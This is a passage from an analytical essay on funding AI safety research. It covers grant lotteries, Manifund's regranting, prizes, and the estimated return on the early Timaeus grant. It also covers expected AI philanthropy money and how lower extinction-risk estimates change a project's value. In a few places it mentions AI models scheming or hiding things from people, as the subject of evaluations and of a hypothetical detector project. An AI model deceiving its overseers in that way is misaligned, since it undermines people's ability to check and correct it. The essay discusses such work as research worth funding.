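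It is also hard to tell whether a model reviews proposals well. According to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), two human reviewers' scores often correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4, which limits how closely any model can match them. At 0.3, even a model that captured everything the reviewers have in common would correlate at about 0.55 with any one of them. A model might still predict results better than people do. A funder could test this by giving the model old proposals whose outcomes it hasn't seen and checking whether it picks the projects that worked.

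### If the projects are equal, draw lots

A funder who believes that the remaining proposals are equal should stop comparing them. Fang and colleagues suggest having reviewers identify the top 20% of applications, then choosing among those at random. Fang and Arturo Casadevall argue for this at more length in *Research Funding*. *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and her co-authors also recommended eliminating the weaker proposals and drawing lots for the rest.

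The case for a threshold is that people find it easier to spot a bad proposal than to rank good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of this contrast comes from where the cut-off falls, since two reviewers can disagree about how bad a proposal is and still both reject it. The reviewers' scores differed more on the poorer applications.

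New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when its panels can't choose between proposals near the funding line. The British Academy's small grants scheme goes further and draws lots among all applications that meet its quality standard.

A lottery saves time. Sempere's exercise took an estimated 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant, so comparing 50 proposals that way would take 130 to 245 hours. A lottery also protects applicants from favouritism and lets the funder fairly compare winners with losers. If half of the losers complete similar research anyway, the grants made less difference than the winners' results suggest.

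The main objection to a lottery is that it discards whatever reviewers do know. Li and Agha found that reviewers' scores were most informative among the best-reviewed applications, where a lottery would ignore them. After accounting for applicants' records, they found no evidence that scores helped screen out research with few citations. However, they studied only funded grants, and the NIH had already rejected most of the weakest proposals.

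A lottery also leaves the average quality of funded projects unchanged, so it can't justify funding projects that all fall below the bar. It might even lower the average if it encouraged people with weak ideas to apply.

### If somebody else can see the difference

A funder who can't judge a proposal may still be able to judge the applicant's past work. Checking it takes little effort, and Sempere's review of early grants found that people with relevant experience did better. But a track record can't fully replace reading the proposal. In Li and Agha's data, a reviewers' score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 20% fewer citations before adjusting for past publications and 15% fewer after, so reviewers had evidently noticed something that a list of publications didn't show.

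Track records are also less informative when success is rare. Suppose half of all researchers have a 20% chance of producing work that others use, and the other half have a 5% chance. A researcher whose only past project succeeded has a 17% chance of succeeding next time, and one whose only past project failed has a 12% chance, barely below the average of 12.5%. A funder should therefore give more weight to a success than to a failure. Hardly anyone has changed how AI systems are built, so a funder can't use track records to estimate a researcher's chance of doing so.

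Newcomers, like the researcher in the $60,000 project, have no record. If funders insist on one, people who were lucky with their first grant can build a longer record, while equally able people can't. A mentor may know more about a newcomer than any record shows, which is one argument for regranting.

When Manifund launched its regranting programme, it planned to allocate about $2 million over six months. It gave 14 regrantors budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each, and expected most grants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. A regrantor could approve a grant without persuading a committee, subject to a check that it was legitimate, legal and in line with Manifund's mission. Manifund published the reasons for every grant, so donors could see each regrantor's record and move money towards those who chose well.

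Letting one person decide has an advantage, but it also makes a weak project more likely to be funded. In the earlier example of the optimiser's curse, a project that would return only $1.00 per dollar had a 31% chance of appearing to clear the bar. If 14 regrantors consider such a project independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one will want to fund it. If they averaged their estimates instead, the average would have a 3% chance of clearing the bar.

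But averaging can lead funders to reject a good project. Suppose one regrantor has worked with the applicant and correctly expects a return of $3.00, while the other 13 have no special knowledge and guess $1.00. The average of all 14 estimates is $1.14, so a committee would turn the project down. Regranting works best when one person has knowledge that the others lack. If everyone has read the same proposal and their opinions differ only by chance, a committee does better.

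Readers of Manifund's announcement raised other problems. An experienced grantmaker preferred working in a team and warned that regrantors might struggle to find good applicants. One of Manifund's founders admitted that grants were going out more slowly than expected. Another reader objected that this founder's wife had a $50,000 budget despite her lack of experience. The founder replied that they both needed to make grants to test their own website, and invited people to judge the grants she had made. Letting people fund those they know best makes conflicts of interest more likely, and publishing the reasons for each grant only partly solves this.

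### If only results will show the difference

Sometimes nobody can tell the good projects from the bad until the work has started. In that case, the funder can make many small grants, like the $10,000 first stage described earlier, and keep funding only the promising projects. This helps if two of the ten projects are good and the first month gives some sign of which. If all ten have the same 1.2% chance, the first month reveals nothing, and the funder has paid to start projects that it then drops.

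Small grants with no follow-up lose this advantage. They can also push researchers towards work that looks good after a month. And a project given a third of the money may make much less than a third of the progress.

A funder can also promise a prize for results, leaving researchers or their backers to decide which projects are worth the risk. In an impact market, investors fund a project in return for a share of any later prize. Manifund's website began as an impact market for a round of small forecasting grants run by Scott Alexander. The same founder remained hopeful about the idea, especially if someone offered a large yearly prize for AI safety, but the experienced grantmaker preferred ordinary grants.

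For the $60,000 project, a funder might offer prizes equal to the values it put on the first three levels of success, including $10 million for changing how AI systems are built. With the chances used so far, the expected prize is $77,000. But if the money arrives after three years and investors want a return of 10% a year, it is worth about $58,000 to them today, so they won't pay for the project. They would also have to trust the funder to have $10 million ready for a result it expects from only three in a thousand such projects.

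Prizes also reward gains without penalizing harm. An investor might back a project that was equally likely to do $10 million of good or $10 million of damage, because the investor can lose no more than the stake. A prize fund would have to refuse payment for work that was reckless from the start, even if it turned out well.

Prizes help most when researchers or investors know something that the funder doesn't. With a $5 million prize for success, someone who knows that a project has a 6% chance can expect $300,000 from it on average, and someone who knows that it has no chance will stay away. If all ten projects have the same 1.2% chance, there are no better ones for the prize to attract. The prize also moves the risk from a fund that could spread it over many grants to people who may not be able to afford one failure.

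## Whether rare successes pay for the failures, and whether more money buys more of them

Lotteries, regrantors and prizes change who gets the money, but most projects will still fail, so the few successes have to be worth enough to make up for the failures. Manifund argues that one of its grants has already been worth more than everything its regrantors have given away.

### From a six-month project to a $160 million grant

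In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave about $143,000 to Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues for a planned six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. The team wanted to know whether singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, could explain sudden changes during training and help with alignment. According to *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025), the main funder was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had mentored Hoogland and so knew things about him that an ordinary donor couldn't.

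This is the closest real case to the $60,000 project, though Hoogland's team had already run a conference on its subject. The researchers launched Timaeus that October and soon received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both funders gave more in 2024, and Coefficient Giving gave it $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026, Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, a new non-profit that also took in researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far and enough to fund more than 2,600 projects at $60,000 each.

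Manifund (2026) asks what the first grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant and compares that with the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

20% × $160 million = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

53 × $143,000 ≈ $7.6 million

Manifund's regrantors had given away $5.2 million in total, so on this reckoning the first grant to Timaeus more than repays all of it.

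The 20% is Manifund's guess and was meant to be conservative. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but Manifund thought Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and now Resolution's head of research, might deserve a lot of the credit.

### What the 53-fold return measures

The claim about the $5.2 million depends on several choices.

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
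|---|---|---|
| Manifund's version | 53-fold | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus deserves 50% of the credit | 133-fold | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus deserves 10% of the credit | 27-fold | $3.8 million |
| Only the guaranteed part of Resolution's grant counts | 36-fold | just under $5.2 million |
| Later investors take 20% each year | 27-fold | $3.9 million |

Resolution is certain to receive only $108 million. The other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing. The last row allows for dilution, which Manifund's sum leaves out. If new investors had taken a 20% share each year from 2024 to 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept 51% of their original stake.

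The main problem is that no market price shows whether Resolution's research is worth more or less than the $160 million it will cost, and better estimates of these numbers wouldn't fix that. Resolution's launch post describes its research as a set of bets, "all of which could fail". Resolution also says that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers build the most advanced systems. By that account, Timaeus has produced research that others use but hasn't reached the third level of success, changing how AI systems are built.

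The grant is still some evidence that the work is valuable, because Coefficient Giving had seen what Timaeus did with its earlier funding. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and if it has misjudged this kind of research, the 53-fold return is wrong for the same reason.

A funder could instead ask how much better the world is because of the first grant. Suppose Resolution returns $1.50 per dollar and Coefficient Giving's next best use of the money would have returned $1.20. Resolution then adds $48 million of value. If a fifth of that is due to Timaeus, and there was a 25% chance that Timaeus would never have started without Manifund, the grant gets credit for $2.4 million. That would be an excellent return, about 17 times the grant's cost, but it is less than half of the $5.2 million.

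The 25% may be too high. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway. But Hoogland said Manifund's money let the team start months earlier, and he was fairly sure it helped with later applications. The $2.4 million doesn't include the value of those extra months.

Manifund compares its success with its whole budget, so choosing the best grant afterwards doesn't hide the cost of the failures. The comparison can still mislead, because people rarely hear from funders that had no success. Suppose 20 programmes each have a budget of $5.2 million and a 5% chance of funding one grant that produces $7.6 million in value, and all their other grants achieve nothing. There is a 64% chance that at least one programme can truthfully say a single grant repaid its whole budget, even though the programmes return an average of only 7 cents per dollar.

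### The rest of Manifund's record

Manifund's other favourite grants were mostly small and early. To pick them, Manifund asked Claude, an AI model, to rank its past grants by how well they had turned out, then featured the ones ranked first to fifth and eighth.

- $7,200 paid for five weeks of Rob Long's research on AI consciousness. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Claude Opus 4.
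- $2,500 was the first funding for Neuronpedia, whose interpretability tools DeepMind and Anthropic now use.
- $190,000 helped a PhD student and an undergraduate build a test of AI models' hazardous knowledge, which became a standard benchmark.
- $38,000 went to ChinaTalk, a part-time newsletter that now has five full-time staff.
- $335,000 went to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming and already had $2 million from other funders.

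Other researchers have used several of these, as well as Joseph Bloom's software library. The rest of the evidence is mostly that the organisations grew and raised more money. Manifund estimates a roughly tenfold return on the Apollo grant, based on the size of a later investment round.

Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund and described his views as low-confidence, also discussed three grants from 2025 that he liked less. One regrantor gave $200,000 to the research organisation Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, which Richardson feared might speed up the development of more capable AI. Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publication at the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Another $100,000 went to SaferAI, a policy group that Richardson worried was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

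None of the three is a failed project. One of Manifund's founders added that the grants weren't necessarily bad, only poor examples of what regranting does best, because they were large and went to established organisations. Hendrycks disputed the criticism of his grant, which had paid for a publication that was then only two weeks old. Neither list includes a small grant that produced nothing, though there must have been some. Manifund has a public dashboard of all its regrants, so an outsider could follow up on each one and count the failures.

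### An attempt to count the successes

Peter Wildeford, then called Peter Hurford, wanted to do this on a much larger scale. In his 2016 proposal, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, he worried that hits-based giving becomes random giving if funders can't identify promising long shots. He suggested taking the ten largest foundations of 1975 to 2000 and dividing the total value of their biggest successes by everything they had spent. If the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people, he would be fairly convinced by hits-based giving. He offered $1,500 to anyone who answered the question to his satisfaction.

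A volunteer came forward in March 2017, and Wildeford and a colleague narrowed the design. The volunteer would score the 20 largest foreign-aid funders on a scale from 1 (relies on proven methods) to 5 (backs long shots), and choose five funders of each kind. From each funder's ten largest grants, the volunteer would pick two that looked likely to have had the highest impact and two that looked average. Wildeford and his colleague would then judge the 40 grants without knowing who had made them. They expected this to take 70 hours and raised the payment to $2,000.

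In August 2017, Wildeford reported that the study wasn't feasible. Most of the large foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the records that did exist usually began after 2000. No finished version seems to have appeared since.

The narrower design wouldn't have measured a success rate, because it would have covered only each funder's largest grants and excluded any expected to be worse than average. It would have missed most of the failures and all the successes that started small, like Timaeus. The original design was closer to what a donor needs because it divided the value of the successes by the total funding.

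Wildeford also gave an example of how good a success has to be to make up for the failures. At the time, 12.5% of Open Philanthropy's grants outside GiveWell's top charities had gone to campaigns against caged hens. If the other grants had achieved nothing, those campaigns would have had to do eight times as much good per dollar as the alternative for the whole portfolio to break even.

One reader objected to using venture capital as evidence. A famous investment firm may do well without much research because the best founders come to it, but a small fund for unknown researchers can't rely on the best applicants coming to it.

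### Is money still scarce?

Even if past successes justified the money spent on the failures, the next dollar might do less good than earlier ones, because the field now has much more money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator, and a $10 million grant for an institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation. But staff time is still its main limit, and by a rough calculation this strongly favours large grants.

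Suppose a grantmaker needs 20 hours to investigate the $60,000 project, which returns $1.40 per dollar, and 100 hours to investigate a $10 million grant that returns $1.25. If the next best use of the money returns $1.20 per dollar, the small grant gains $12,000 over it, or $600 per hour of staff time. The large grant gains $500,000, or $5,000 per hour. A funder with plenty of money and few staff should choose the large grant, although it does less good per dollar. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

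Like EA Funds, Coefficient Giving thinks money is worth more now than in two years, because organisations take time to grow and other donors may soon bring much more money. It adds that transformative AI may arrive within a few years.

Expecting new money matters even to a funder who is unsure about the timing of AI. Suppose the bar for funding is $1.20 of value per dollar today and falls to $0.90 in two years because many new donors have arrived. A dollar invested at 5% a year grows to $1.10 by then and buys about $0.99 of value, so the funder should accept any project today that returns more than $0.99 per dollar. If a success is worth $5 million, the lowest acceptable chance of success for a $60,000 project drops from 1.44% to about 1.2%. But a funder who lowers the bar for this reason will have spent too freely if the donors don't come.

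### What has arrived by December 2026

Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (September 2026) linked the next wave of AI safety funding to two stock-market listings. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has delayed its own listing, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), so the OpenAI Foundation still can't sell its shares on a public market.

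The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, or $1 for every $4,000 it owned. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on its tax filing, the foundation approved another $1 billion over the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million.

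Little of this has visibly reached independent alignment researchers. The Foundation's first $100 million programme was for life sciences. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that another $50 million went to 163 American community organisations, including arts groups and local newspapers. The Foundation's plans for AI resilience include basic research on making models safer. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Foundation launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) puts that programme's grants at over $130 million, but the figure is uncertain and also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the protection of young people. OpenAI the company has supported alignment more directly. In February it promised $7.5 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds independent research, but usually in grants of more than $60,000.

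The sums connected with Anthropic are even bigger, but charities have received almost none of the money. Canelakes (2026) describes three sources in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Source | Estimated value | When charities might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $76 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
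| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell, and the pledge isn't binding |

These estimates use share prices between $83 and $95 and will change with the market. Employees may also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that have no deadline for passing the money on to charities.

In the meantime, Anthropic has made smaller commitments, including $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco area and $200 million for work on AI and jobs. The first $500,000 of the San Francisco money went to a food bank and three other groups. Anthropic also gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of these commitments pays for projects like the $60,000 one. Kumar Garg, who runs an organisation that matches donors with scientific work, warns in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for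 a charitable windfall* that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

Some of the new money may reach small projects through organisations that already have it. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for funding other people's alignment research. But Resolution doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and it admits that recruiting experienced people may reduce opportunities for newcomers. Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, enough for 33 projects at $60,000 each. Someone applying in December 2026 may still find money scarce, even though the field as a whole has more than its grantmakers can handle.

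### What more money does to the next grant

Manifund says the first donation to the mentoring programme MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than an extra donation would be today. It doesn't show how it reached that estimate, but a decline is plausible. Funders try to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar tends to buy less.

Suppose the field contains 100 projects with a 3% chance of success, 200 with a 2% chance and 400 with a 1% chance. Each project costs $60,000, each success is worth $5 million, and funders can tell the groups apart.

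| Total budget | Last projects added | Expected successes in total | Cost per extra success | Return per dollar on the last projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 100 at 3% | 3 | $2 million | $2.50 |
| $18 million | 200 at 2% | 7 | $3 million | $1.67 |
| $42 million | 400 at 1% | 11 | $6 million | $0.83 |

More money keeps producing more successes, but the cost of each one triples. At a budget of $42 million, the last 400 projects return far less than the portfolio's average of $1.31 per dollar. That average is still above the bar of $1.20, so a donor who looked only at it would keep giving. The success of Timaeus is even less useful than the average as a guide to the next grant, because it may have been the best of its year.

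If the bar itself falls to $0.80 because the field has run out of better uses for its money, the last 400 projects become worth funding, though their chance of success is still 1%. An applicant whom funders rejected two years ago may therefore win funding with the same proposal, but that wouldn't mean the idea has improved.

More money can also improve the odds. It can pay for computing, a second researcher or another six months, and attract people who would not otherwise have applied. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and has started a programme to find founders for new projects. Resolution also sees experienced founders as a bottleneck. If they are right, some of the new money will go into competing for the same few people. Resolution already pays well above what non-profits and universities normally offer. If competition raised the cost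 of the $60,000 project to $90,000, its expected value of $84,000 would be only $0.93 per dollar spent.

Manifund proposes recruiting more people to give the money away. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because they know of opportunities the professional hasn't seen. In a discussion of the Timaeus case, a reader suggested rewarding early funders by repaying their stake out of a large funder's later grant. Repaying Manifund's $143,000 would have used less than 0.1% of Resolution's grant. Such repayments would also end what Manifund calls "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. But they would reward early funders for guessing what Coefficient Giving will like, whether or not their grants reduced risk.

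### If the remaining risk is smaller than people thought

The $5 million value of a success also depends on how much danger is left to remove. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the new figure assumes no further progress on alignment.

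His reason was the behaviour of recent language models. In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple argued that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models went from merely imitating human values to grasping what it means to be good. A month earlier, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

If a successful project removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk, then each success is worth about a seventh as much when the risk falls from 45% to 6.5%, the midpoints of Dalrymple's two ranges. The $60,000 project would then return $0.20 per dollar instead of $1.40, assuming its possible harm shrinks in proportion. A project whose success used to be worth $5 million would need a 10% chance of succeeding instead of 1.44%. A funder who gave equal weight to Dalrymple's old and new estimates would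 value the $60,000 project at about $0.80 per dollar, still below the bar.

The drop is smaller if a success adds a fixed amount to the log odds of survival, the measure that Yudkowsky proposed. For small improvements, the gain in the chance of survival is then proportional to

risk × (1 − risk),

which is largest when the risk is 50%. Going from 45% to 6.5% cuts the value of a success to about a quarter. Someone who had started at 95% and come down to 45% would value the same project about five times as much as before. Becoming more optimistic can therefore make alignment research look better or worse, depending on where a person starts.

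How far extra work would lower the risk matters most. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try" and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the risk from misalignment down to 7%. A research programme would remove 0.45 percentage points of risk if it cut a 45% risk by a hundredth, but 0.65 if it cut a 6.5% risk by a tenth. If alignment is easier than expected, there may be less risk to remove, but each project may remove more of it.

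Many of Dalrymple's colleagues didn't adopt his new view. Ivan Vendrov had thought Dalrymple understood the dangers better than almost anyone, but found his new writing "quite strange and under-discussed". Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said researchers are still working "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. Hubinger and Greenblatt also expect serious difficulties to begin when people have to oversee systems more capable than themselves. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation.

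A commenter on *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?* similarly argued that most of the risk comes from the far more powerful systems that would follow a few years after the first transformative ones. *How hard a problem is alignment?*, whose author has also become less worried, estimates that the work is only 10–20% complete. It calls for the field to more than double its growth rate, because at the present pace the work wouldn't be finished in time.

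This disagreement affects some projects more than others. The $60,000 project would test its detector on today's models, which Dalrymple finds reassuring. If he is right, they may seldom mislead anyone in a way that matters, and the detector would have little to detect. If Leike is right, the detector is valuable mainly if it still works on a model that hides things better than people can find them, and six months of tests on current models can provide only weak evidence that it will.
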